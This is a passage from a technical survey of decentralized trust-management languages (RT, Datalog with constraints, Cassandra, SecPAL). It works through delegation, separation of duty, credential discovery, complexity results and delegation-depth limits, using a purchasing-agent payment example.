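Alpha.payRaise ← Alpha.evaluatorOf(this).goodPerformance
```

Li and colleagues proved that an evaluator can compute all the memberships that follow from a set of RT1 credentials in time O(*MN*^(*v*+2)). Here *M* is the total size of the credentials, *v* is the largest number of variables in any one of them, and *N* is at most the number of credentials times the number of parameters per role. This is polynomial only if *v* is bounded. An intersection of *k* roles with *p* parameters each can contain *kp* variables, so an outsider can still write an RT1 credential that takes a long time to evaluate. Limiting intersections to two roles would reduce the maximum to 2*p*.

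A related language, RT2, groups objects such as files the way roles group principals. To cover ranges and directory trees, a later version of RT switched from plain Datalog to Datalog with constraints, the subject of the next section.

RT can also limit who benefits from a delegation. *RTML*, by Li, Mitchell and colleagues, describes an XML format for RT credentials and gives the example of a firewall administrator who may grant access to certain hosts at Stanford, but only to people with a Stanford ID. An administrator without an ID can grant access without being able to use it, which was not possible in SPKI.

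### Actions that need several people

Separation of duty means requiring two or more people for a sensitive task, so that nobody can commit fraud alone. Role-based systems often enforce it by forbidding anyone to hold two conflicting roles. That rule is not monotonic, and checking it requires complete information about who holds which role. SPKI and KeyNote offer thresholds such as "any two of these five keys", but whoever writes the policy has to list the keys and update the list whenever a keyholder joins or leaves.

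RTT introduces manifold roles, whose members are sets of principals that must act together. Two operators build them. `A.r ⊙ B.s` combines a member of each role and allows one principal to fill both places. `A.r ⊗ B.s` requires different principals. A bank that wants a manager, two cashiers and an auditor to approve a transaction can write:

```
Bank.twoCashiers ← Bank.cashier ⊗ Bank.cashier
Bank.mgrCashiers ← Bank.manager ⊙ Bank.twoCashiers
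Bank.approval    ← Bank.auditor ⊗ Bank.mgrCashiers
```

Suppose Bea and Carl are the cashiers, Bea is also the only manager, and Eve is the auditor. `Bank.twoCashiers` contains the set {Bea, Carl}. `Bank.mgrCashiers` also contains {Bea, Carl}, because Bea may count as both manager and cashier. `Bank.approval` contains {Bea, Carl, Eve}, but it would be empty if Carl were the only auditor. People in a small organization can therefore hold several roles and still be unable to approve their own work.

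The number of possible sets grows quickly with their size, so each manifold role must have a declared maximum set size. If that maximum is *t* principals, the time bound becomes O(*MN*^(*v*+2*t*)).

The ⊗ operator compares keys, so one person with two keys could pass as two people. *RTML* addresses this with identity roles. The bank certifies every key under its holder's employee number, and the evaluator treats keys with the same number as one person. Li and colleagues acknowledged that this helps only where an organization can reliably link keys to people, which they considered a difficult problem.

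### Acting with part of one's authority

A principal often does not want to use all its roles at once. An administrator may log in as an ordinary user for routine work, and a process acting for a user should get only the rights it needs. In earlier trust management systems, a request implicitly used all of the requester's rights. The requester could withhold some credentials, but that fails if the service fetches credentials on its own.

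RTD adds delegation credentials, which let the recipient use a role without becoming a member of it. Li and colleagues use the term "role activation" for a person acting in a role, such as "Alice as SOrg.employee", where SOrg is the organization that employs Alice. Alice can pass this activation to a program by signing a credential, and the program can then act as Alice the employee. A person who starts a software agent can give it part of their authority in the same way.

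SOrg has a purchasing policy that shows how this works. Every employee may submit an order, every manager may approve one, and managers also count as employees. SOrg places the order only if different people take the two steps:

```
SOrg.place ← SOrg.submit ⊗ SOrg.approve
```

Alice and Bob are both managers. In Li and colleagues' version, Alice submits the order herself. Suppose she instead starts an agent and delegates to it only the role activation "Alice as SOrg.employee". The evaluator tracks this with the predicate `forRole(B, D, R)`, which means that B acts for D in D's capacity as a member of R. RTD treats a request as another recipient of delegation, so the agent makes its request by delegating the activation to order 17. The table omits the prefix `SOrg`.

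| Step | Conclusion | Derived from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `forRole(alice, alice, manager)` | Alice's membership |
| 2 | `forRole(alice, alice, employee)` | every manager is an employee |
| 3 | `forRole(agent_3, alice, employee)` | Alice's credential for the agent |
| 4 | `forRole(order_17, alice, employee)` | the agent's request |
| 5 | `forRole(order_17, alice, submit)` | employees may submit |
| 6 | `forRole(order_17, bob, approve)` | Bob's role as a manager and his signed approval |
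| 7 | `forRole(order_17, {alice, bob}, place)` | steps 5 and 6 |

The agent cannot approve orders, because no rule leads from `employee` to `approve`. It also cannot gain authority by signing a claim to act for "Alice as SOrg.manager". That claim becomes a rule that applies only if the agent already acts in that capacity, and Alice never delegated that capacity to the agent. Step 3 also fails if Alice is no longer an employee or manager.

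Alice's name stays in the second position throughout, and the ⊗ operator compares the names there. If she lent one agent the right to submit and another the right to approve, both would count as Alice and the order would fail. If SOrg instead directly made one agent an employee and the other a manager, they would count as two principals. Lending a role is therefore safer than granting membership when a rule depends on independent approval.

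A borrowed role is also weaker than membership because it gives no authority to define roles. Li and colleagues' translation of `A.r ← A.s.t` requires `forRole(Y, Y, A.s)`, which holds only if Y is itself a member of `A.s`. Suppose `SOrg.reviewer ← SOrg.manager.reviewer` lets managers choose reviewers. An agent that acts for "Alice as SOrg.manager" can approve orders, but the reviewers it names will not be recognized.

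The agent can, however, lend "Alice as SOrg.employee" to another program, which can lend it again, and RTD does not limit the number of steps. Li and colleagues relied on auditing here, since the proof shows for whom a request was made. Alice can also write "Alice as all", which lets the recipient act for her in every role she belongs to. The rule contains a variable for the role, so it also covers roles she acquires later. A plain `all`, without her name, also passes on the roles that others have lent her.

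Longer chains work the same way. In another example, a server deletes a file only at the request of a user on a trusted workstation. The workstation's key delegates its status to the operating system, which delegates it to a login process. The user, Alice, delegates her status as a user to the same process. The process passes both statuses to a network channel, and the request reaches the server with both. Each program keeps the chain of delegation credentials leading to it and passes the chain on. These credentials usually expire sooner than role definitions and accompany the request, as do many of the signed tokens that AI agents use today.

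RTML left out RTD, and the Java engine that Li and Mitchell described in 2003 handled only RT0. The case for RTD therefore rested on a formal translation and worked examples rather than on experience with a running system.

### Finding the chain

The four credentials in the EOrg example come from three issuers, and someone has to find them. Li and colleagues represented credentials as a directed graph, in which `A.r ← e` becomes an edge from `e` to `A.r`. Their algorithm adds edges for linked roles and intersections once it has found the paths that justify them. A principal belongs to a role exactly when a path leads from the principal to the role. Alice's path runs through `StateU.student` and `EOrg.university.student` to `EOrg.preferred`. The edge between the two student roles depends on another path, from StateU through `ABU.accredited` to `EOrg.university`.

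Backward search starts at a role and follows edges in reverse to find all its members. Forward search starts at a principal and finds all the roles it belongs to. To check whether Alice is a preferred customer, a program can use either search or run both until they meet. Two short searches often take less computation than one long one, because the number of branches can grow exponentially with path length.

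When all credentials are stored in one place, backward search takes at most O(*N*³ + *NM*) time and forward search at most O(*N*²*M*), where *N* is the number of credentials and *M* is their total size. Both need O(*NM*) space. Without large intersections, *M* is roughly proportional to *N*, so doubling the number of credentials multiplies the worst-case time by about eight. An earlier algorithm for SPKI/SDSI had a similar worst case but first computed the consequences of every credential. That works well for a small pool that rarely changes, but it is wasteful when millions of credentials are irrelevant to the request.

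Distributed storage can also cause a search to fail even though all the credentials exist. Suppose ABU keeps both credential (2), which names it as EOrg's authority, and credential (3), which accredits StateU. A search from EOrg shows that the proof needs a member of `EOrg.university`, but not that ABU can supply one. A search from Alice reaches StateU, which has no record of its accreditation. Neither search leads to ABU, and asking every principal on the network is impractical.

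Storing every credential with its issuer would avoid this, and Li and colleagues say SD3 assumed that arrangement. But EOrg would then have to search through the students of every accredited university to find Alice. Storing every credential with its subject would make ABU keep one from every company that relies on its accreditation.

Li and colleagues solve this by giving each role name a storage type. The types for this example require EOrg to keep its definitions of `preferred` and `university`, while members keep their credentials for `accredited` and `student`. EOrg therefore holds (1) and (2), StateU holds (3), and Alice holds (4). Forward search goes from Alice through StateU to `ABU.accredited`. Backward search reaches the same role from EOrg, and nobody has to contact ABU or look at another student's records.

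The type rules reject combinations that would leave a gap in a chain. If all credentials follow the rules, a search from both ends can find a chain whenever one exists. In a longer version of the paper, Li, Winsborough and Mitchell (2003) proved that their distributed algorithm retrieves every credential in such a chain. Mao, Li and Winsborough later presented a version for roles with parameters in *Distributed Credential Chain Discovery in Trust Management with Parameterized Roles and Constraints*.

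The guarantee depends on holders being online and willing to answer. Because RT is monotonic, a missing credential can only cause a wrongful refusal. Holders may also want to keep a credential private, so Winsborough and Li designed a protocol in which two parties build a chain together and reveal credentials step by step.

### Agreeing on what a role means

`EOrg.university.student` only makes sense if every university uses `student` in the same way. StateU might give the role to anyone who registers for a class, while EOrg means people enrolled in a degree program. EOrg would then give discounts to people who aren't in a degree program, even though every signature was valid and every proof correct.

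RT addresses this with application domain specification documents, which define shared vocabularies. Each document declares role names, the number and types of their parameters, and their storage types. It also explains in ordinary language when an issuer should grant each role. For example, an accrediting board could publish a document saying that issuers should grant a student role only to people enrolled in a degree program. Credentials refer to the document by its web address, and Li and Mitchell suggested adding a cryptographic hash so that changes to it could be detected. They compared the documents to header files in C, which declare names for other files to use.

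The vocabulary defines `student`, but StateU decides who its students are. Two organizations that use the word differently refer to different documents, so the software treats their roles as unrelated. The software can also reject a credential that has text where the document requires a year. It cannot check whether StateU followed the written conditions, so EOrg has to trust StateU on that.

Vocabularies also need to change. If a firewall role has a host parameter and its administrator later creates a new role that adds a port number, existing delegations would not cover the new role. RTML therefore lets a document declare the new role as a more restricted version of the old one, so earlier delegations apply to it without being signed again.

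### The purchasing example in RT

The payment service from the earlier sections could combine RT1, RTT and RTD in this policy, with amounts in whole units of currency:

```
Pay.lead    ← Finance.lead
Pay.agent   ← Finance.agent
Pay.agent   ← Pay.lead.helper
Pay.pay(?I) ← Pay.agent ⊙ Pay.owner(?I, ?Amount:[0..4999])
```

These credentials cover the helper's request to pay invoice `inv_88`:

```
Finance.lead            ← Lead1
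Lead1.helper            ← Helper7
Pay.owner(inv_88, 3200) ← Dora
```

The payment service derives that Helper7 belongs to `Pay.agent`. Helper7 signs the request as a purchasing agent, and Dora signs the same request as the invoice's owner. Together they satisfy `Pay.pay(inv_88)`.

The limit of 5,000 now appears in the policy, whereas Binder needed another program to decide which invoices were `small`. Replacing ⊙ with ⊗ would stop a purchasing agent from approving an invoice it owns. Expressing that restriction in plain Datalog would require a predicate that lists every pair of different principals. The search algorithms can also handle these credentials, at least in principle, so the helper need not collect them all in advance.

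Dora's approval is more natural to express in Binder, where she signs `approved(inv_88)`, a statement about an invoice. RT roles contain principals, not invoices. Without RTD, Dora would have to name the helper as someone who may pay the invoice, even if she knows nothing about the company's agents. With RTD, she can sign the payment request as its owner, whichever agent makes it. RT's fixed forms work well for questions about who someone is, but they express facts about other things only indirectly. Like Binder, RT leaves the application to prevent a second payment.

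The ban on further appointments fails in RT for the same reason as in Binder. If Lead1 signs `Lead1.helper ← Helper7.helper`, everyone Helper7 appoints becomes a purchasing agent. Delegation Logic could limit the number of steps, but Li and colleagues left delegation depth out of RT. The payment service can at least limit who becomes a helper by replacing the third line of its policy:

```
Pay.appointed ← Pay.lead.helper
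Pay.agent     ← Pay.appointed ∩ Finance.registered
```

Helper7 could then add only agents that the finance office has registered. The finance office would have to register every possible helper beforehand, which makes it less convenient to let the lead agent appoint them.

If the finance office also makes Lead1 a purchasing agent, Lead1 can lend Helper7 the activation "Lead1 as Pay.agent" instead of appointing it. Helper7 could then request payments but would gain no power to define roles. It could still lend the activation to Helper8, and the payment service would accept Helper8's request. The proof would show that the authority came from Lead1, so an auditor would know where to start investigating, but only after the payment had been made.

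## Keeping decisions computable, 2003 to 2005

In the RT version of the purchasing example, the payment service can always decide whether Helper7 may pay a given invoice, because evaluating a fixed set of credentials always finishes. The company may also want to know whether an outsider could ever become a purchasing agent. It cannot find out by evaluating the current credentials, because the answer depends on credentials that other principals have not signed yet.

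*Datalog with Constraints* (Li and Mitchell, 2003) showed that no algorithm can compute the set of all requests that KeyNote assertions authorize, even though each single request is easy to decide. KeyNote's conditions can contain arithmetic, so an assertion may require the whole numbers in a request to satisfy a polynomial equation with any number of unknowns. To decide one request, an evaluator puts its numbers into the equation and calculates. But no algorithm can tell, for every such equation, whether any whole numbers satisfy it. Li and Mitchell had never come across a trust management policy that needed such arithmetic, and concluded that KeyNote's condition language was too expressive.

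### Ranges, directories and dates

Plain Datalog cannot express some common permissions. No finite list of facts can define "under 5,000" or grant access to everything that may ever appear in the directory `/pub/rt`. Function symbols could describe paths of any length, but evaluation would no longer be guaranteed to terminate. RT1 credentials could test whether a year or an amount in another credential fell within a range, but they could not grant the range itself, because every variable in the head of a rule must also occur in its body.

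Li and Mitchell proposed using Datalog with constraints as the basis for trust management languages. A constraint domain is a kind of value, such as numbers or directory paths, together with the conditions that rules may place on it. A single fact with a constraint can cover infinitely many cases:

```
can_pay(lead_1, Amount) :- Amount < 5000.
```

When the evaluator applies a rule, it combines the rule's constraints with those of the facts it uses. It then eliminates the variables that do not appear in the head, leaving an equivalent condition on the remaining variables. Evaluation stops when earlier results already cover every new fact.

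In one of Li and Mitchell's examples, A lets B connect to certain machines and pass on any part of that permission. B then makes a grant to D that is narrower in some respects and wider in others. With dates filled in, the evaluator derives the last column:

| | A's grant to B | B's grant to D | What D may do under A's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | any under `stanford.edu` | `cs.stanford.edu` and any under it | `cs.stanford.edu` and any under it |
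| Port | 80 | any | 80 |
| Dates | 1 to 30 June | 15 June to 15 July | 15 to 30 June |

This narrowing of a right as it passes from one principal to another is called attenuation. B need not know A's limits, because A's rule applies them to whatever B grants. But the constraints do not limit the number of delegation steps. B can sign a rule that accepts D's grants, and A's rule will then accept them too, within the same limits.

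### Which constraints are safe

Li and Mitchell call a constraint domain tractable if evaluation takes polynomial time in the size of the whole program, provided each rule stays below a fixed size. The usual measure in database research, which holds the rules fixed, is too weak when principals delegate by adding rules.

Constraints on directory trees are tractable because any two directories are either disjoint or one contains the other. Combining two of these constraints therefore gives either a contradiction or one of the originals, so the evaluator never creates a new constraint.

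Overlapping numeric ranges create new constraints, but only a limited number. Take the constraints "at most 10", "at least 5" and "from 1 to 5" on whole numbers. Their endpoints divide the number line into five pieces: below 1, 1 to 4, 5, 6 to 10, and above 10. Every overlap is made up of these pieces, and the number of pieces grows only in proportion to the number of constraints. Finite sets of values work similarly.

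A policy can use all three domains and stay tractable if no constraint mixes them. Within each domain, a constraint may compare a variable with constants or require two variables to be equal. A company could therefore set one limit for all agents, but the rule `Amount < Limit`, with a different limit for each agent, is outside this tractable class because it tests whether one variable is less than another.

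A richer domain can easily lose the guarantee. Letting rules add one to a number brings back the endless successor rule that plain Datalog excludes. Datalog with addition and comparison of integers can express any computable function, so no algorithm can decide every request.

In the second example, a variable can stand for a set of permissions, and a rule can require one set to be a subset of another. Li and Mitchell start with *n* groups of *n* permissions and write *n* rules for each group, with each rule excluding a different permission. A derivation uses one rule per group, so every combination of rules gives a separate result, *n*ⁿ in all. With *n* = 10, a hundred rules produce ten billion facts. An evaluator can still answer a single query quickly in this example, but it cannot compute all the consequences in advance.

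### Cassandra

RT had gained parameters, manifold roles and constraints in separate extensions. Becker and Sewell objected in *Cassandra* (2004) that such additions would never cover every policy and that each one changed the meaning of the language. Their language, Cassandra, has a small fixed core and treats the constraint domain as a replaceable module. With only equality, Cassandra is as expressive as plain Datalog. With constraints on sets, its policies can encode NP-complete problems. Even the constraint *x* − *c* < *y*, where *c* is a positive whole number, can make some policies undecidable.

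To ensure that evaluation terminates, Becker and Sewell look for constraint domains that are constraint compact, meaning that any infinite collection of constraints over finitely many variables and constants has a finite part that already covers the rest. The evaluator therefore cannot keep finding new facts forever. Few expressive domains meet this condition, so Cassandra's design adds a check, before a policy runs, that variables in risky constructs such as sets and function calls will have definite values by the time the evaluator would need to eliminate them. SecPAL, which Becker later helped design, guarantees termination through simpler conditions on how each rule is written.

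Cassandra's constraints can compare two variables, which makes it possible to limit delegation depth, the number of further times that a principal may pass on a right. Becker and Sewell gave rules for administrators. Adapted to purchasing agents, they are:

```
canActivate(X, appoint(Y, N)) :- hasActivated(X, agent(Z, N)).
canActivate(Y, agent(X, M)) :- hasActivated(X, appoint(Y, N)), 0 <= M, M < N.
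```

A principal must activate a role before using it. In `agent(Z, N)`, `Z` is the principal who made the appointment and `N` is the agent's rank. If the lead agent has rank 1, it can appoint Helper7, whose rank must be at least 0 and less than 1, so Helper7 gets rank 0. Helper7 can still activate the role for appointing Helper8, but the appointment has no effect because no rank is both at least 0 and less than 0.

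This enforces the ban on further appointments that Binder and RT could not express. In those languages, the lead agent could also sign a rule adopting all of Helper7's appointments. A Cassandra credential can contain constraints but no other conditions, so the lead agent would have to appoint each of Helper7's candidates itself.

### A policy for national health records

Becker and Sewell tried out Cassandra on a policy for the electronic health record system that the National Health Service was planning for England. They worked mainly from a 570-page specification for suppliers. Their policy has 310 rules, 58 roles and 10 actions, spread over four kinds of service:

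| Service | Rules | Roles |
|---|---|---|
| Index showing where each patient's record is stored | 17 | 4 |
| Shared health records | 98 | 18 |
| Model hospital | 168 | 31 |
| Registration authority for staff and organizations | 27 | 5 |

Becker's dissertation, also titled *Cassandra* (2005), contains a later version with 375 rules.

Only 28 of the original 310 rules directly permit an action. Another 136 determine who may deactivate a role or when a role ends automatically. For example, if a hospital cancels a patient's registration, the patient's agents lose their roles and the clinicians lose their access to the patient. An example that shows only who gains access therefore leaves out much of what a real policy must cover.

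In one scenario, a patient hides an alcohol-related liver problem from everyone except clinicians who treat him as general practitioners. To do this, he activates a role whose parameters are sets, one of which is "every specialty except general practice". A clinician can read the entry only if the number of matching restrictions is zero. When surgeons find abnormal liver values during an operation, the head of the team overrides the restriction, and the system flags the override for the hospital's privacy officer to investigate.

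The study also changed Becker and Sewell's view of which features matter. Separation of duties, a standard example in research on access control, did not occur. Delegation was less common than appointment, in which the person who assigns a role need not hold it. Appointment rarely took its standard form. For instance, a patient may appoint at most three agents, and the patient's general practitioner can also register an agent, but the patient can dismiss only the agents they appointed.

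The prototype handled even the most complex requests within fractions of a second, but this is weak evidence of how a national service would perform. The prototype simulated the network, left out signatures and did not yet support role deactivation. Becker and Sewell had tested it with up to 10,000 patients, while the planned system would hold up to 100 million records. In theory, some policies in this constraint domain take prohibitively long to evaluate. The health policy avoided this because its recursion was shallow and most variables received definite values early.

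The experiments also raised a privacy problem. Users wanted to know why the system had refused a request, but an explanation can disclose more than the refusal itself. In Becker and Sewell's example, a parent learns from the explanation that their daughter has blocked access to her records about abortion.

### Restrictions on future changes

The termination guarantees for RT and Cassandra apply to a policy as it stands. In *Beyond Proof-of-compliance* (2005), Li, Mitchell and Winsborough studied what RT policies could permit after other principals add or remove statements. They describe the possible changes with two lists of roles. Nobody may add a statement that defines a growth-restricted role or remove one that defines a shrink-restricted role. A company would usually leave outsiders' roles unrestricted and restrict the roles it controls, because it can repeat the analysis before changing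 its own roles.

The analysis then answers questions about every state that the permitted changes can reach:

- **Safety:** Could a particular outsider ever gain access? Will access always stay within a given set of principals?
- **Availability:** Will a particular principal keep access whatever the others do?
- **Containment:** Will everyone in one role always be in another? For example, will everyone with access be an employee?

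Availability is easy to check because RT is monotonic. The analyst deletes every removable statement and evaluates the rest. Anyone who still has access has it in every reachable state, since extra statements can only add members.

To check safety, the analyst assumes the worst case, in which every role that may grow contains everybody, including a stand-in for all principals the policy does not mention. The resulting Datalog program gives an upper bound on who could ever belong to each role. Both checks take at most cubic time in the size of the policy.

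### How an outsider becomes a purchasing agent

Suppose an outside contractor runs Helper7, and the company controls the payment service, the finance office and Lead1. A simplified purchasing policy has five statements:

```
(1) Pay.lead     ← Finance.lead
(2) Pay.agent    ← Pay.lead
(3) Pay.agent    ← Pay.lead.helper
(4) Finance.lead ← Lead1
(5) Lead1.helper ← Helper7
```

The company restricts all the roles it controls. Safety analysis shows that only Lead1 and Helper7 could then be purchasing agents, whatever the contractor signs.

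An administrator now wants any purchasing agents that the company adds later to have helpers as well, and replaces statement (3) with this one:

```
(3) Pay.agent ← Pay.agent.helper
```

The change looks harmless. The purchasing agents are still Lead1 and Helper7, so every test with the current credentials gives the same result as before. The upper bound, however, now includes everybody:

| Step | Possible membership | Reason |
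|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lead1 in `Pay.agent` | (4), (1) and (2) |
| 2 | Helper7 in `Pay.agent` | step 1, (5) and the new (3) |
| 3 | anyone in `Helper7.helper` | the contractor controls this role |
| 4 | anyone in `Pay.agent` | steps 2 and 3 and the new (3) |

The linked role refers to itself, so each new purchasing agent can appoint others. The contractor can make Mallory a purchasing agent just by signing `Helper7.helper ← Mallory`.

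The company can keep the new arrangement if it also requires registration:

```
Pay.candidate ← Pay.lead
Pay.candidate ← Pay.agent.helper
Pay.agent     ← Pay.candidate ∩ Finance.registered
```

These statements replace (2) and (3). The contractor can still propose Mallory, but Mallory becomes an agent only if the finance office has registered her. `Finance.registered` contains `Pay.agent` in every reachable state, because the only statement that defines `Pay.agent` requires registration and nobody may add another.

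Containment suits this purpose better than safety. Li and colleagues found it unnatural to list either every principal who should never have access or everyone the company might one day hire. A containment requirement stays valid as people and agents come and go. A security officer could keep a list of these requirements and check it before each change to a restricted role. Such checks can also prevent anyone from holding two conflicting roles, which a monotonic language cannot do by itself. They work only if everyone who controls a restricted role waits for the result before changing it.

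### The cost of analysis

Containment is harder to check than safety or availability because no single best or worst state settles it. An added statement can break a containment by putting someone in the smaller role, or restore it by putting the same person in the larger one. Li and colleagues proved how the cost depends on the forms of credential that a policy uses:

| Forms of credential | Deciding one request | Safety and availability | Containment |
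|---|---|---|---|
| Single members and whole roles | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| The same, plus intersections | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| The same, plus linked roles | polynomial | polynomial | PSPACE-complete |
| All four forms | polynomial | polynomial | PSPACE-hard, in coNEXP |

A coNP-complete problem is as hard as checking that a logical formula is always true, and all known methods take exponential time in the worst case. Intersections lead to such formulas because an intersection works like "and", and several statements defining one role work like "or".

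Linked roles allow chains of any length. In the faulty purchasing policy, an outsider can become an agent as Helper7's helper, as that helper's helper, and so on. To check containment, an algorithm must compare all such routes into one role with all the routes into another. This problem is PSPACE-complete, so it needs only a polynomial amount of memory but is at least as hard as any problem in coNP. For all four forms together, which are as expressive as RT0, Li and colleagues showed that if containment fails, some counterexample is at most exponential in the size of the problem, but they left the exact complexity open.

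These are worst cases, and some containments are easy to prove. In the repaired purchasing policy, the proof needs only the one statement that defines `Pay.agent`. Li and colleagues suggested combining a method that never wrongly confirms a containment with one that never wrongly rejects one. The answer is certain when the two methods agree.

All of these problems are at least decidable. Harrison and colleagues proved in 1976 that no algorithm can decide safety in general for the older access matrix model, in which a table records each subject's rights over each object. System designers using that model can define their own commands for changing the table, and such commands can simulate any computer program. RT principals can only add or remove credentials in four fixed forms, and Li and colleagues identified this as the main reason analysis is possible.

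A language feature can therefore add little work when a service decides a request but make the policy much harder to analyze. With linked roles and intersections, decisions stay polynomial, but containment becomes much harder to check. KeyNote's arithmetic adds little work to a single decision but makes even a fixed policy impossible to analyze in general. Cassandra's counting rules let a patient hide a record, but they also allow a new statement to take access away. The shortcuts for safety and availability rely on monotonicity, so they do not work for these rules. Cedar, a later policy language from Amazon, gives up some expressive power so that automated tools can analyze its policies.

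## SecPAL, 2006 to 2010

Cassandra could limit how many times principals passed on a right, but a policy author had to build the limit out of ranks and number comparisons. SecPAL, the Security Policy Assertion Language, builds the limit into its delegation construct. Blair Dillaway and Brian LaMacchia at Microsoft wrote the original design for grid computing, in which organizations pool computers and data so that a job from one site can run at another. Moritz Becker, a designer of Cassandra, then formally defined the language with Fournet and Gordon at Microsoft Research. The three suspected that few people used earlier policy languages because they were hard to use, so they made SecPAL statements read almost like English. They first described the language in a 2006 technical report, *SecPAL*, and revised it in *Design and Semantics of a Decentralized Authorization Language* (2007), with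 a journal version in 2010.

### Assertions and deduction rules

SecPAL policies and credentials both consist of assertions with this form:

```
A says fact if fact1, ..., factn, c
```

`A` is the issuer, the facts after `if` are conditions, and `c` is a constraint on values such as dates, amounts or file paths. Each fact has a subject and a verb phrase, as in `Helper7 is a purchasing agent`. Policy authors define most verb phrases, but `can say` and `can act as` are built in. `A says B can say fact` means that A accepts the fact if B asserts it. `A says B can act as C` means that everything A accepts about C also holds for B.

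In Binder, a condition can name its source, as in `L says helper(H)`. SecPAL conditions have no `says` because they always belong to the issuer of the assertion. A fact can move from one principal to another only through `can say`, which carries a subscript. If A says that B `can say0` a fact, B must assert it on its own authority. With `can say∞`, B may also rely on others.

Three rules define what follows from a set of assertions, which Becker and colleagues call the assertion context. In a service, it contains the local policy and the credentials that came with the request. Each conclusion has a flag, 0 or ∞, shown here in brackets:

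```
(cond)        the context contains  A says fact if fact1, ..., factn, c
              A says fact1 [D], ..., A says factn [D], and c is true
              ---------------------------------------------------------
              A says fact [D]

(can say)     A says B can sayD fact [∞]
              B says fact [D]
              ---------------------------------------------------------
              A says fact [∞]

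(can act as)  A says B can act as C [D]
              A says C verbphrase [D]
              ---------------------------------------------------------
              A says B verbphrase [D]
```

The first rule also replaces every variable in the assertion with a constant. `D` stands for either flag but must keep the same value throughout a rule. The second rule's conclusion always has the flag ∞, so a proof of a conclusion with flag 0 cannot use `can say` at any step.

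### The purchasing example in SecPAL

The payment service, `Pay`, can express all the company's rules in five assertions:

```
(1) Pay says Finance can say0 x is a lead agent
(2) Pay says Finance can say0 x is a purchasing agent
(3) Pay says x can say0 y is a purchasing agent if x is a lead agent
(4) Pay says x can say0 i is approved if x owns i
(5) Pay says x can pay i if
      x is a purchasing agent, i is approved, i has amount a, a < 5000
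```

Assertion (3) lets the lead agent appoint helpers and, through its subscript, stops those helpers from appointing others. Helper7's request to pay invoice `inv_88` comes with three credentials, and the service adds two facts from its own records:

```
(6)  Finance says Lead1 is a lead agent
(7)  Lead1 says Helper7 is a purchasing agent
(8)  Dora says inv_88 is approved
(9)  Pay says Dora owns inv_88
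(10) Pay says inv_88 has amount 3200
```

| Step | Conclusion | Flag | Derived from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `Pay says Finance can say0 Lead1 is a lead agent` | ∞ | (1) |
| 2 | `Finance says Lead1 is a lead agent` | 0 | (6) |
| 3 | `Pay says Lead1 is a lead agent` | ∞ | steps 1 and 2, by the `can say` rule |
| 4 | `Pay says Lead1 can say0 Helper7 is a purchasing agent` | ∞ | (3) and step 3 |
| 5 | `Lead1 says Helper7 is a purchasing agent` | 0 | (7) |
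| 6 | `Pay says Helper7 is a purchasing agent` | ∞ | steps 4 and 5, by the `can say` rule |
| 7 | `Pay says inv_88 is approved` | ∞ | (4), (8) and (9), in the same way |
| 8 | `Pay says Helper7 can pay inv_88` | ∞ | (5), (10), steps 6 and 7 |

SecPAL lets Dora sign a statement about the invoice, which was awkward in RT, and lets the policy include the 5,000 limit, which Binder could not express.

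Now suppose that Lead1 tries to let Helper7 appoint others, and Helper7 appoints Helper8:

```
(11) Lead1 says Helper7 can say0 x is a purchasing agent
(12) Helper7 says Helper8 is a purchasing agent
```

To accept Helper8, the service would have to derive `Pay says Helper8 is a purchasing agent`. A search backward from this goal fails:

1. None of Pay's own assertions yields the fact directly, and none uses `can act as`, so the proof must end with the `can say` rule.
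2. Pay accepts appointments only from Finance and Lead1. Finance has signed nothing about Helper8, so the proof needs `Lead1 says Helper8 is a purchasing agent` with flag 0.
3. Assertions (11) and (12) do yield that statement, but with flag ∞.
4. Lead1 has signed nothing else from which the statement follows.

If assertion (3) used `can say∞`, the result in step 3 would be enough and Helper8 could request payments.

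### Fixed numbers of steps

SecPAL has no subscripts between 0 and ∞, but nesting `can say0` gives any fixed depth. The company could add this assertion to allow one more round of appointments:

```
(13) Pay says x can say0 y can say0 z is a purchasing agent if x is a lead agent
```

Pay now accepts Lead1's statements about who else may appoint agents. From (11) it derives `Pay says Helper7 can say0 Helper8 is a purchasing agent`, and (12) completes the appointment. Helper8 cannot appoint Helper9, because Pay accepts an agent added by Helper7 only if Helper7 asserts the appointment directly. Each additional delegation step requires another assertion with one more `can say0`.

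The subscripts must match exactly. In Becker and colleagues' version of this example, Alice uses a nested `can say0` to let Bob delegate one step further, and Bob then names Charlie with `can say∞`. They conclude that Alice accepts Charlie's statements, but this follows from the three rules only if Bob also writes `can say0`.

### Attempts to get around the limit

Delegation Logic and XrML, a language for digital-rights licenses, let an author write any whole number as the delegation depth. Becker and colleagues found that a delegate could defeat this limit by introducing a second predicate. In the purchasing example, Lead1 would replace (11) with two assertions, and Helper7 would use the new predicate:

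```
Lead1 says x is a purchasing agent if x is a candidate
Lead1 says Helper7 can say0 x is a candidate
Helper7 says Helper8 is a candidate
```

Lead1 has formally delegated only the choice of candidates, so a limit on appointing purchasing agents does not apply. In SecPAL, the first deduction rule applies the same flag to the conditions. Pay needs `Lead1 says Helper8 is a purchasing agent` with flag 0, so it also needs `Lead1 says Helper8 is a candidate` with flag 0. Helper7's statement cannot supply that.

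Becker and colleagues proved more generally that a principal's conclusion with flag 0 depends only on assertions that the same principal issued. This holds because the `can say` rule cannot produce flag 0 and the other two deduction rules never change the issuer. They allowed only two subscripts because they thought it would be much harder to give the same guarantee for arbitrary whole-number depths.

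The guarantee does not stop Lead1 from repeating Helper7's choices as its own, and neither would SD3's fact-only certificates. Lead1 could even run a script that signs whatever Helper7 sends. But it cannot sign a blanket rule in advance, because the safety conditions described below require each new agent's name to appear in something Lead1 has signed. Helper7 could also submit requests on Helper8's behalf under its own key, and then no statement about Helper8 would exist.

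As in Binder, an administrator can remove the limit by mistake with one added rule:

```
Pay says x is a lead agent if x is a purchasing agent
```

Helper7 then counts as a lead agent and can appoint Helper8, who can appoint Helper9, and so on. Each appointment uses `can say0` correctly, but Pay keeps issuing new permissions to appoint. The subscript limits only the delegation it appears in, so an administrator still has to check what the rest of the policy permits.

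### Safety conditions

An assertion is safe if it meets three conditions:

1. The facts after `if` do not contain `can say`.
2. Every variable in the constraint also occurs elsewhere in the assertion.
3. If the fact before `if` does not contain `can say`, each of its variables also occurs in a fact after `if`.

The third condition rules out `FileServer says x can read Foo`, which would let everyone read Foo. A policy author can add `if x is a user` and then let people register themselves with `FileServer says x can say0 x is a user`. The 2006 version of the conditions rejected the registration assertion because it required the principal before `can say` to be a constant or to occur in one of the assertion's own conditions.

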